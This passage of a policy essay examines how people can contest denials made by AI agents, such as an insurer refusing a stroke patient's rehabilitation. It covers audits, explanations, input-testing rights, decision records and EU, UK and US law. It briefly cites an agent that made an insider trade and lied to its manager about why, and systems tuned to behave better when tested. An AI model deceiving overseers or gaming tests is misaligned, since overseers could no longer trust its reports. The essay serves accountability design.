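Under New York's definition, the insurer could avoid an audit by saying that its nurses give the agent's recommendation no more weight than the doctor's request. That claim would be harder to disprove for an agent than for a tool that scores résumés, because the agent also selects the records the nurse reads. A nurse who never saw the physiotherapist's note might believe the denial was their own decision.

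A threshold based on the number of cases is much harder to dispute. An insurance regulator could require an audit from any insurer whose agent handles more than, say, 10,000 treatment requests a year, regardless of who confirms the decisions. If the regulator published a list of those insurers, as the European Commission does with platforms, anyone could see whose report was missing. Because Temu and XNXX were on the Commission's list, KPMG could report that they had not published their audit reports with the others in the second round. New York employers can't be checked this way because nobody can draw up such a list of them.

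The audit would also need a defined calculation and a limit. New York's law prescribes a calculation but sets no limit, while the DSA requires auditors to judge compliance with duties that it often leaves vague. The regulator could supply both by setting a maximum rate of wrongful denials. An impact ratio would also be useful but could not replace this measure. If the agent approved 90% of men's requests and 90% of women's, the ratio would be 1, even if the denied 10% included every stroke patient who deserved rehabilitation.

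Finally, the regulator would have to repeat some of the auditors' tests, though not many, since the Comptroller's staff learned a great deal from 32 companies. It could also require a new auditor to address each of the previous auditor's unresolved negative findings, so that an insurer could not avoid them by changing auditors.

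## What a person needs in order to contest an automated denial

An audit can estimate how many deserving patients the insurer's agent refuses, but it can't determine whether the agent was wrong about a particular patient. To settle that, the stroke patient has to contest the denial with someone who can change it. Explanations, recourse and complaints are easy to mistake for contesting a decision.

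An explanation gives the reasons for a decision. If the letter had read "not medically necessary, because you can walk ten metres unaided", the patient could understand it but still couldn't check whether anyone had measured the distance. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time, while accepting that the first was correct. If the insurer writes, "You would qualify if your scan showed that the swelling had gone down", the patient could have another scan in a fortnight and apply again. This advice is useful, but it does not show that the denial was wrong, and if it was wrong, the patient loses two weeks of rehabilitation by following it. A complaint expresses dissatisfaction, and the insurer can settle it by apologising for the tone of the letter without changing the denial.

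Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims at a future decision, from contestation, which aims at a past one. They also distinguish two standards of evidence. A triggering standard requires the patient to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. An overturn standard requires evidence strong enough to reverse the decision. A patient who notices that the denial letter never mentions physiotherapy might meet the first standard, but would probably need the physiotherapist's note to meet the second.

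### Why an explanation is not enough

Companies often explain automated decisions with counterfactuals, which are statements of the form "you would have been approved if...". Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that these cannot show that a decision was wrong, even when the person reasons well from them. Applied to the insurer, their argument goes like this:

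1. A counterfactual shows that the agent would have approved a very similar patient, say one who can walk nine metres instead of ten.
2. Patients that similar should get the same decision.
3. The agent is therefore wrong about at least one of them.
4. The counterfactual does not show which one. The agent may have been right to refuse the patient who walks ten metres and wrong to approve the other.
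5. The counterfactual therefore gives no sufficient reason to reverse the denial.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because a rule needs a cutoff. A lender can refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old, since only the adult has the legal capacity to borrow. But rejecting the premise doesn't help the patient, because the counterfactual then doesn't show an error.

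Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other common methods. LIME approximates a model near one case with a simple weighted sum, which indicates whether each fact raised or lowered the result. If more severe weakness made approval less likely, the patient could infer that the model's probabilities were wrong for someone similar, though every decision might still be right. Anchors identify a set of facts that almost guarantees a particular decision. When those facts seem to justify the opposite decision, the agent has probably made a mistake about someone similar, but perhaps not about this patient. Most models make some errors, so an error about someone else is a weak reason to overturn a patient's denial.

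Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Every denial has many true counterfactuals. A rejected job applicant might have got an interview with another year's experience, with a doctorate, or if they were of a different race. Only the last helps the applicant contest the decision, though they can't act on it to get a better result next time. The employer chooses which counterfactual to disclose and has good reason to withhold that one. Disclosing them all would also be laborious. Checking for discrimination by race and sex takes three counterfactuals (race alone, sex alone, and both together), because a model might favour only white men, and checking ten characteristics in the same way would take 1,023.

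Huang and Grote are more hopeful than Freiesleben and colleagues that the right counterfactual can help a person contest a denial. They think "you would have been offered an interview if you were white" can be enough to demand a review. They disagree less than it seems, because Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence that warrants reversal and deliberately leave discrimination aside.

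### Evidence that a decision was wrong

The simplest ground for contesting a decision is incorrect data. If the agent wrongly recorded "no physiotherapy assessment" and the correct entry would have led to approval, the denial is wrong by the insurer's own method. Both papers accept this ground. Huang and Grote give the example of a bank that refuses someone a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for their debts. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it included that figure, so the bank would do better to show applicants the data it holds.

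Freiesleben and colleagues also accept overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the system didn't use, such as the early drafts of a student accused of cheating. Huang and Grote describe a similar problem, in which a model can be accurate overall but wrong about an individual who doesn't fit its general pattern. In their hypothetical example, a model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan man because vegans often lack iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron.

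The third ground in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose the insurer trains ten models that differ only in arbitrary settings, and all ten perform equally well. Seven would refuse the stroke patient and three would approve. At least three models are wrong whichever decision is correct, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this patient, assuming that the data are accurate.

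Freiesleben and colleagues say this evidence can warrant reversal, which seems too strong to me. The guaranteed chance of error is the smaller of the two shares, so it cannot exceed 50%, and the calculation alone cannot show that a denial was probably wrong. It is still a good reason to have a doctor look again, so it meets what Huang and Grote call the triggering standard but not the overturn standard.

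Only Huang and Grote's list includes discrimination. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. To contest the rejections as discriminatory, Behm needed to know that a better test result would have led to an interview. He also had to show that his disorder affected the result and had little bearing on the work.

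This evidence works best when the company wants to get its decisions right. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that it does, but acknowledge that many disputes are adversarial. An insurer saves money when it refuses to cover treatment, so the patient needs more than good evidence.

### Five points at which a challenge can fail

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, identifies five ways in which a challenge can break down. The stroke patient could meet any of them.

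| Failure | What the patient would face | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | A letter with only the words "not medically necessary" | The rule and the facts behind the denial |
| Reasons without evidence | A letter that cites a walking distance, but no access to the measurement | The data, and a way to test the system |
| Evidence without a forum | The complete file, but only telephone staff to discuss it with | Someone with authority to reverse the denial |
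| A forum without standards | A reviewer who can reject the appeal for any reason | Published criteria and earlier rulings |
| Standards without a remedy | A ruling that the denial was wrong, but no rehabilitation | A duty to correct the decision |

Fixing one failure may only expose the next. A law that requires better letters doesn't help a patient whose appeal goes to someone who has no power to grant it. Stewart's basic requirement for a remedy is a correction, but Abiri wants remedies to repair the rules as well as the outcome. Under Abiri's approach, the insurer would have to pay for the patient's rehabilitation and stop its agent from deciding requests when a document search has failed.

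Published work on AI agents covers monitoring more than appeals. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found clear descriptions of monitoring records in 37, but a clear account of how someone could contest an agent's action in only one. They chose sources rich in technical detail and saw only public material, so some of the systems may have appeal routes that these sources don't describe. Still, they are right that a company can keep a perfect log while the person affected has no reference number to quote and nowhere to send an appeal.

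### What 168 cases reveal about access to evidence

Stewart thinks researchers have neglected the second failure, reasons without evidence. To see how much access to evidence matters, Stewart surveyed 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025. In the 120 resolved cases, claimants with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%). "Some access" could mean the data and the decision logic, or only the system's outputs. Success meant a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

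The quality of the explanation made no visible difference. Claimants in four cases received detailed reasons but no evidence, and all four lost. These cases are consistent with the view that the quality of the explanation doesn't matter, but four are far too few to prove it.

Stewart says the larger gap almost certainly reflects selection, so it doesn't show that access causes success either. Lawyers turn away people whose cases they cannot prove. Claimants who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may give up before a ruling, which removes likely losses from the count. Judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong, so the strength of a case could explain both the access and the victory. Government agencies had access in all 34 of their resolved cases, and they can choose which cases to bring.

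The coding adds to the doubt. Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same answer about access in 47. This shows that Stewart was consistent, but not that a second coder would agree. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable allegations and no access if their allegations stayed general. Specific allegations are probably more likely to win anyway, so this rule would link access to winning even if access itself made no difference.

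The totals also differ from the paper's list of cases, which adds up to 94 successes in 101 cases with access and 1 in 14 without. The list counts three losses as cases without access, though the text describes them as cases with it. The New York Comptroller's review of Local Law 144 seems to appear twice, both times as a success. These discrepancies don't eliminate the difference in success rates, but they make the exact percentages unreliable.

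Stewart cites six claimants who sued online platforms to argue that evidence is not always enough. He codes all six as having full access to the evidence, and all six lost, mainly because a US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The principle is sound, but the coding is doubtful, since courts generally dismissed these claims before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The survey can't show whether evidence helps patients, because none of its lawsuits over automated denials by UnitedHealth, Cigna and other health insurers had reached an outcome. Figures from insurers' own appeals bear on that question more directly.

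Stewart's best argument, which does not depend on the numbers, is that a person challenging a denial should get to see the evidence, so that they lose only if it is against them.

### A right to test the system with altered inputs

Stewart proposes letting people test the system that refused them, so that they can get evidence without a lawsuit. Within 30 days of a refusal, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of their own case and see how the result changes. The company would have to run these on the version of the system that made the decision. If the company had not kept that version, the reviewer would presume in the person's favour.

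In Stewart's invented example, Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, scores 0.42 in an automated hiring screen with a pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. The employer then has to justify the difference to an independent adjudicator, although the difference does not prove age discrimination or entitle Maria to the job. A large move up the ranking would also require this justification, even if she still failed the screen.

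The stroke patient could replace "weakness on the left side" with the equivalent term "left hemiparesis". If the agent then approved the request, the insurer would have to explain why the wording mattered. The patient could also attach the physiotherapist's note, but would think of this only after learning that the agent had never read it. Testing therefore works much better once the patient has seen the data behind the decision. Few patients recovering from a stroke could design such tests alone. Stewart suggests a standard set of 10 to 15 tests that the company runs on request, and Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know the medicine and the system.

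One objection is that patients or their doctors could game the system by learning which words win approval. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to map a complex system, and that investigators have used paired applications to detect housing discrimination since 1968 without the gaming that critics predicted. The first reply is weaker for simple rules. If approval depends on a cut-off in one number, each query can halve the remaining range, so ten queries can find the cut-off among 1,024 values, and fifty can find five cut-offs. But a patient who discovers the insurer's walking-distance rule has learned something the insurer should have published, and would still need genuine medical records to get a real approval. Fraudsters could use the same knowledge to escape detection, so Stewart would let only licensed representatives test fraud-detection systems.

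Companies can also cheat on the tests by making a system behave better when it detects one, so regulators would have to submit some altered cases unannounced through the ordinary application route.

Huang and Grote warn that someone with enough queries could reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information from it. Capping queries reduces this risk, but they acknowledge that it also gives honest claimants fewer chances to find the evidence they need. Stewart's starting figure is fifty queries, which regulators could adjust.

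The trade-secret objection has a similar answer, since the person sees scores and results, not the model's code or training data. Freiesleben and colleagues, who propose comparable "what-if" access, admit that even this could expose proprietary information. They reply that if a company cannot give people the means to contest its decisions, perhaps it should not automate them. I find that persuasive for hospital care, because the insurer, not the patient, chose to use the agent.

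### Why an agent's denial is harder to reconstruct

A simple scoring model usually gives the same score to the same data, but an agent may give it different scores, which makes both the patient's tests and any later review less reliable.

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 runs of AI systems on invented financial tasks, such as deciding whether to escalate a suspicious transaction. Depending on the model and task, agents that used tools reached the same decision in every run for 64% to 100% of cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may be more or less consistent. More runs are also more likely to reveal inconsistency. If a system gives its usual answer nine times in ten and a single alternative otherwise, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs only 43%.

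An agent can also act differently in runs that end in the same decision. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, an agent quarantined a faulty record in all three runs but tried to alert a human in only one. Someone who compared only the final decisions would have missed the difference.

Suppose the insurer's agent approves the stroke patient's unaltered request in three runs out of ten. If the patient rewords the request, tests it once and gets an approval, the new wording may not have caused it. Ten runs of each version would give a fairer comparison but use 20 of the patient's 50 queries. The inconsistency is itself a reason for review, much like disagreement among equally good models, because the insurer would have no better reason to trust the run that produced the denial than one that produced an approval.

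Some of this variation is avoidable. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), commercial models can answer identical inputs differently even at their least random setting, because of how providers batch requests and because they update models without notice. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites experiments in which fixing the settings reproduced a model's output almost word for word, and one in which fixing the hardware reproduced it exactly. An insurer that runs its own model could get close to this, but if an insurer rents its model, the version that produced the denial may no longer exist.

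The agent's tools create a separate problem, because they may return different results if the hospital has corrected its files since the denial. If a reviewer runs the agent again on live records, the agent may find the physiotherapist's note and approve the request. That would help the patient but would not explain the original refusal. A controlled replay gives the agent the same tool results as before, so the insurer must have saved them. The replay also needs a rule for what happens if the agent makes a tool call it did not make the first time.

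### A decision record that a reviewer could use

The reviewer therefore has to rely on what the insurer stored at the time. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on agents that trade shares and found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. They rank an agent's own account of its reasons as the weakest evidence. In one experiment they cite, an agent made an insider trade and then gave its manager a false reason for it.

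The insurer's decision record would need the following parts:

| Part of the record | Entry for the stroke patient | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and times | One number shared by the letter, the log and the appeal | Which run produced the denial |
| Request | The doctor's request for twenty days, as received | What the agent had to decide |
| Document searches | Every query, result and error, including 12 of 52 documents lost to a timeout | What the agent failed to obtain |
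| Material given to the model | The full text at each step, including anything from the agent's memory | What the model had in front of it |
| Rules | The rehabilitation rule, its version and the result of each condition | Which condition the agent treated as unmet |
| System version | Version 3.1, with its prompts, settings and tools, and the exact model | Whether a replay uses the same system |
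| Output | The denial and the agent's stated reason, labelled as its own account | What the agent decided and how it explained itself |
| Human involvement | Who clicked "confirm", what they could see and how long they took | Whether anyone reviewed the denial |
| Effects | The letter, changes to the claim file and any later corrections | What the insurer has to undo |

Most of these fields already exist in some system or proposal. The software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) logs the full text sent to the model at every step. It also records the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported, because a name may not always refer to the same model. The audit events in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) include every rule's result and the policy version. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds who approved an action, what permission the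 agent had and what it changed.

With this record, a reviewer would see the timeout, obtain the twelve missing documents, read the physiotherapist's note and apply the rule. That would be enough to overturn the denial without running the agent again. To help find the cause, the insurer could replay the decision, running the agent once with the 40 documents it originally had and once with the note added. If the agent still refused with the note, the insurer would have found a second fault, but the patient would still qualify because eligibility depends on the rule, not on the agent's answer. The insurer could then search its other records for denials that followed a timeout.

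Complete records are expensive to store and full of medical information. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that some inputs are too large or sensitive to keep in full. Keeping only a hash of each document would save space and protect privacy, but it would show only whether the document had changed, not what the agent had read. For denials, the insurer should keep the full documents under restricted access, at least until the time for appeals and lawsuits has passed. The patient's copy can be much shorter, as long as it lists the documents the agent used and the ones it failed to get, and has the same reference number as the full record.

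Records can also fail in the cases where people need them most. In Khatchadourian's experiments, when a decision had changed between runs, the logging software rewrote the logs and replaced the tool results with empty lists, so nobody could check what evidence the agent had. Ren and colleagues suggest a test that would catch this, in which auditors pick decisions at random and, using only the records, try to reproduce them or explain why they cannot. The insurer could have an outsider do this with twenty denials before any patient appeals.

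## Legal rights to an explanation and to human review

The stroke patient's right to see the decision record, or to make the insurer put it before a reviewer, depends on where they live and who refused them. European and British law gives the strongest rights to people refused by a machine without human involvement. In the United States, banks and welfare offices have much stronger legal duties to the people they refuse than most other organisations do.

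### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 22 allows them only when a contract makes them necessary, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The limits are tighter for health data, so the insurer would usually need the patient's explicit consent before its agent could decide a treatment request alone.

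The insurer might try to avoid all this by having an employee click "confirm". The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about a lender that refused someone a loan after the German credit bureau SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau would owe no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. Judge Lin saw a similar gap in *Mobley v. Workday*. The SCHUFA ruling does not settle how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score, but the same reasoning should cover an employee who confirms three hundred denials a day from an agent's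 summaries.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court ruled that this requires an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides what the person may see.

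The Court also suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling people how different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation might be lawful and still not show the stroke patient that the denial was wrong. The GDPR's separate right to a copy of one's data might help more, if the copy shows which documents the agent used.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which organisations may make fully automated decisions. A company could then rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. People would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The proposal is separate from the 2026 amendments to the AI Act and does not seem to have become law by early December 2026.

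### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a human took part in the decision. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and it must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not require anyone to review or correct the decision. The stroke patient may not be able to use this right, because the list omits private insurers' decisions on claims.

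The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act may have existed on paper since August 2026, because the 2026 amendments do not seem to have postponed the chapter that contains it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the rules that classify stand-alone systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. It is hard to see how anyone could use the right before those rules apply.

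### Human involvement and human intervention in the UK

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must give the person information about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

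The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, distinguishes human involvement from human intervention in its draft guidance on these duties, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). Involvement happens while an organisation is making a decision, and intervention happens when someone asks for a review afterwards. The reviewer must be able to change the decision, and should have suitable training and access to all the original data and any new evidence the person provides. Spot checks do not satisfy the duty to provide human intervention, because the person affected must be able to start the review.

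If human involvement is meaningful, the decision no longer counts as solely automated, and the right to human intervention no longer applies. If a nurse carefully reads the 40 documents that the insurer's agent retrieved and agrees with its recommendation, the patient has no right to intervention under these provisions, even though neither the nurse nor the agent saw the physiotherapist's note. A careful first reader prevents some errors but cannot replace an appeal, and treating the two as alternatives gives companies a reason to add just enough human involvement to avoid the duty to provide intervention.

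### Colorado's law and its unfinished rules

Colorado avoids this problem by covering systems that influence a decision, even if a person makes the final one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers systems whose output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. It excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. That exclusion could matter a great deal, because a summary that omits a decisive document can determine the outcome without recommending anything.

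A deployer must tell people in advance that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and explain how to find out which system and data it used. The person can have factual errors corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output.

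The statute leaves the details to the attorney general. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the notice to give specific principal reasons and disclose any score. If missing information caused the refusal, the notice would have to state this and identify what the deployer needs. But the draft accepts "health condition information" as a sufficiently specific reason, which is hardly more informative to a patient than "not medically necessary".

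Whether a review is commercially reasonable would depend on seven factors, including the harm done, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review and the deployer's size. The deployer would have to prove that a review was unreasonable, and the draft presumes a review is reasonable when the refusal severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need. In one of the department's examples, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its system lists rental violations but does not record that investigators cleared the tenant of some of them. Rerunning the system would only repeat the mistake, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's new evidence. In another example, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer need only confirm that the system worked and that the customer's credit score was below the minimum.

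None of this would help the stroke patient, because the act treats insurers covered by Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms as compliant in their insurance business. It also largely exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, which include health insurers.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The people it covers cannot sue under it, but they keep any existing rights to sue, for example over discrimination. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix is possible. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the department would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

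The department revised its draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, some of the rules are due before 1 January, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

Businesses want weaker protections. Crenshaw (2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The October draft presumes that a system influenced a decision if the system's output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because it covers cases where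 a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion independently. That can happen, but only the deployer knows how its reviewer worked, and the draft lets the deployer rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Without such a presumption, deployers could decide for themselves that the law does not apply, as employers do in New York City.

### The court challenge and federal policy

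In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Colorado law that Senate Bill 26-189 later replaced. The state and xAI jointly asked for a delay. The resulting order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), also covers the replacement law. It bars the attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Enforcement was still suspended on 8 October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). According to National Law Review, many of xAI's claims are moot because the new law drops the duties on algorithmic discrimination that were central to the lawsuit. But if the order remains in force, nobody will be able to enforce Colorado's act when it takes effect on 1 January.

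The federal government also opposes laws of this kind. Executive Order 14365 directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force and singled out Colorado's earlier law as excessive. An executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself; that requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Writing in *A view from DC* on 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected both Colorado's law and California's new rules to take effect on 1 January.

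### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's rules apply to a business only if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Its system must also make a significant decision without human involvement. As in the UK, the rules don't apply if a human understands the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

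A covered business must let people opt out of the automated decision or give them an appeal to a human who can overturn it. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for systems that only assess an applicant's ability to do a job or a course, provided the systems work for that purpose and do not discriminate unlawfully.

Opting out of an automated decision can prevent an error, but people have to do it before they know whether the system would refuse them. They can appeal after a refusal, but an appeal helps only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the system. The business chooses which of the two to offer, and it will probably prefer appeals because few of the people it approves will ask for one.

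### American rules on credit and public benefits

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also gives the applicant the right to get a free copy and dispute errors in it. These duties apply whether a person or a computer makes the decision, so a lender cannot avoid them by adding an employee to the process. The applicant has no right to a human reviewer but can sue.

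The US Constitution gives more protection when public benefits are at stake. It forbids government to take away property without due process of law, and courts treat a benefit to which someone is legally entitled as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that New York had to hold a hearing before stopping welfare payments. The state had to notify recipients of its reasons and let them present evidence and question witnesses before an impartial official, who had to base the decision on the evidence presented at the hearing.

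Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing. It weighed the importance of the benefit to the person, the risk of error and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. For example, suppose a wrongful cut-off does $6,000 of harm and a hearing reduces the chance of one from 8% to 2%. The hearing prevents an average of $360 of harm, so it is worth holding if it costs $300. Courts do not do this calculation, which also leaves out the value of being heard. Colorado's test of commercial reasonableness uses similar factors but applies them to private companies.

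Due process also applies when an agency uses software. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge found that Idaho's tool for setting the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities was so unreliable that it violated their right to due process. The stroke patient could make a similar argument against a state health programme, but generally not against a private insurer.

| Law | Trigger | Notice and reasons | Correction | Reviewer | Deadline | Enforcement |
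|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Significant decision by machine alone | Notice of automated decisions; on request, the logic applied | Inaccurate data | A human who can change the decision, under the contract and consent exceptions | One month, with up to two more | Authorities and private lawsuits |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on a listed high-risk system | On request, the system's role and the decision's main elements | None | None | None stated | National authorities |
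| UK | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Inaccurate data | A trained human who can change the decision | One month, with up to two more | The ICO and private lawsuits |
| Colorado | System materially influenced the decision | Advance notice; description within 30 days | Factual errors | A trained human with authority, where commercially reasonable | 45 days for review in the August draft | Attorney general only |
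| California | System replaces human decision-making | Advance notice; on request, how the system reached its output | General privacy-law right | A human with authority, if the business offers appeals instead of an opt-out | Generally 45 days for access requests | State privacy agency and attorney general |
| US credit law | Refusal of credit, automated or not | Specific principal reasons | Errors in a credit report | None | 30 days for notice, and usually for a dispute | Regulators and private lawsuits |
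| US due process | Government withdraws a benefit | Notice with reasons | Through the hearing | An impartial official | Before or after payments stop, depending on the case | Private lawsuits |

### A bonus refused by a web form

Much also depends on a country's older law, as a hypothetical case shows. Mrs Ratatouille, a restaurant owner, applies online for a €5,000 bonus for businesses that lost money during the Covid pandemic. She believes she meets every condition. The platform blocks her application and shows a message that she is not eligible, without naming the condition she failed. An official then tells her that the block amounts to a formal refusal. In *Case 1*, Zußner and Wang (2026) work out what she could do, as do lawyers from other countries.

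In Germany, she may first have to show that a decision was made at all, because she can appeal only against a binding official act and the message on her screen could count as mere information. In Austria, the refusal counts as an official decision. An administrative court would establish the facts for itself and decide whether she should have received the bonus.

A French court could annul the refusal because it lacked the required statement that an algorithm was involved. She could also ask for the data and parameters applied to her case and, where relevant, their weights, which is more than the GDPR clearly guarantees. But annulling the refusal would not pay her the €5,000. French law also lets officials use machine-learning systems they cannot explain only to support a human decision.

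Leonardo Parona adapts the case to the EU's own institutions and concludes that refusing her without a hearing or reasons would breach her right to good administration. If the conditions are precise, the Court of Justice might decide that she qualifies and possibly order payment. Parona doubts that the platform is a high-risk system, so Article 86 of the AI Act would probably give her nothing.

She could challenge the refusal in court in both Estonia and China, whatever kind of software the agency used. In cases about tree-felling permits, an Estonian court has held that an authority remains responsible for a decision even if a computer program proposed it. Wang adds that in China she could demand an explanation and refuse a fully automated decision.

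These answers rest mostly on ordinary administrative law, and the newer rules on algorithms add comparatively little. The newer rules matter much more to someone refused by a private bank or insurer, who has no such body of law to rely on. The case also shows that a right to have a court decide the claim can be more valuable than a right to the best explanation, since Mrs Ratatouille would do better before an Austrian court with that power than with a full list of French parameters and a fresh application.

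### Whether people correct a machine's mistakes

A right to human review helps only if reviewers disagree with the machine when it is wrong. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists would do this. They asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

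Human reviewers can introduce errors as well as miss them. In a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people online predicted defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. They were less accurate than the score alone and could not tell how accurate their own predictions or the score were. The score also pushed their risk predictions up for Black defendants and down for white ones.

Evidence from real work is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a faulty child-welfare system displayed some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the staff who screened calls were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike a reviewer who sees only an agent's summary, the staff had other information about the family. In Dutch experiments, Saar Alon-Barkat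 and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. Part of the difficulty may be that reviewers defer to any earlier judgement, whether it comes from an algorithm or a colleague.

Most of these studies concern people who see a machine's advice while making the first decision. A reviewer on appeal already knows that someone objects, and often why. That probably makes mistakes easier to find, but the experiments do not test this directly.

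### Green's criticism and the replies to it

Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that people mostly cannot perform the oversight expected of them. Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and shifts the blame for failures onto front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before deployment.

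This is persuasive about oversight that exists mainly to make an algorithm acceptable. It is weaker against appeals, which people need even when the first decision was entirely human. The better lesson is that an organisation should have to show that its reviewers find mistakes, and several changes could improve their chances:

- **Independence.** Colorado's August draft asks for a reviewer who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did, whenever feasible. It also protects the reviewer from retaliation and from steering by senior managers.
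- **A first judgement without the machine.** In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), measures that made people think before accepting AI advice, such as having them decide first, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People liked those measures less.
- **Enough time.** An employee who confirms 300 denials in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. A minimum time would not guarantee careful reading, but it would rule out workloads that make it impossible.
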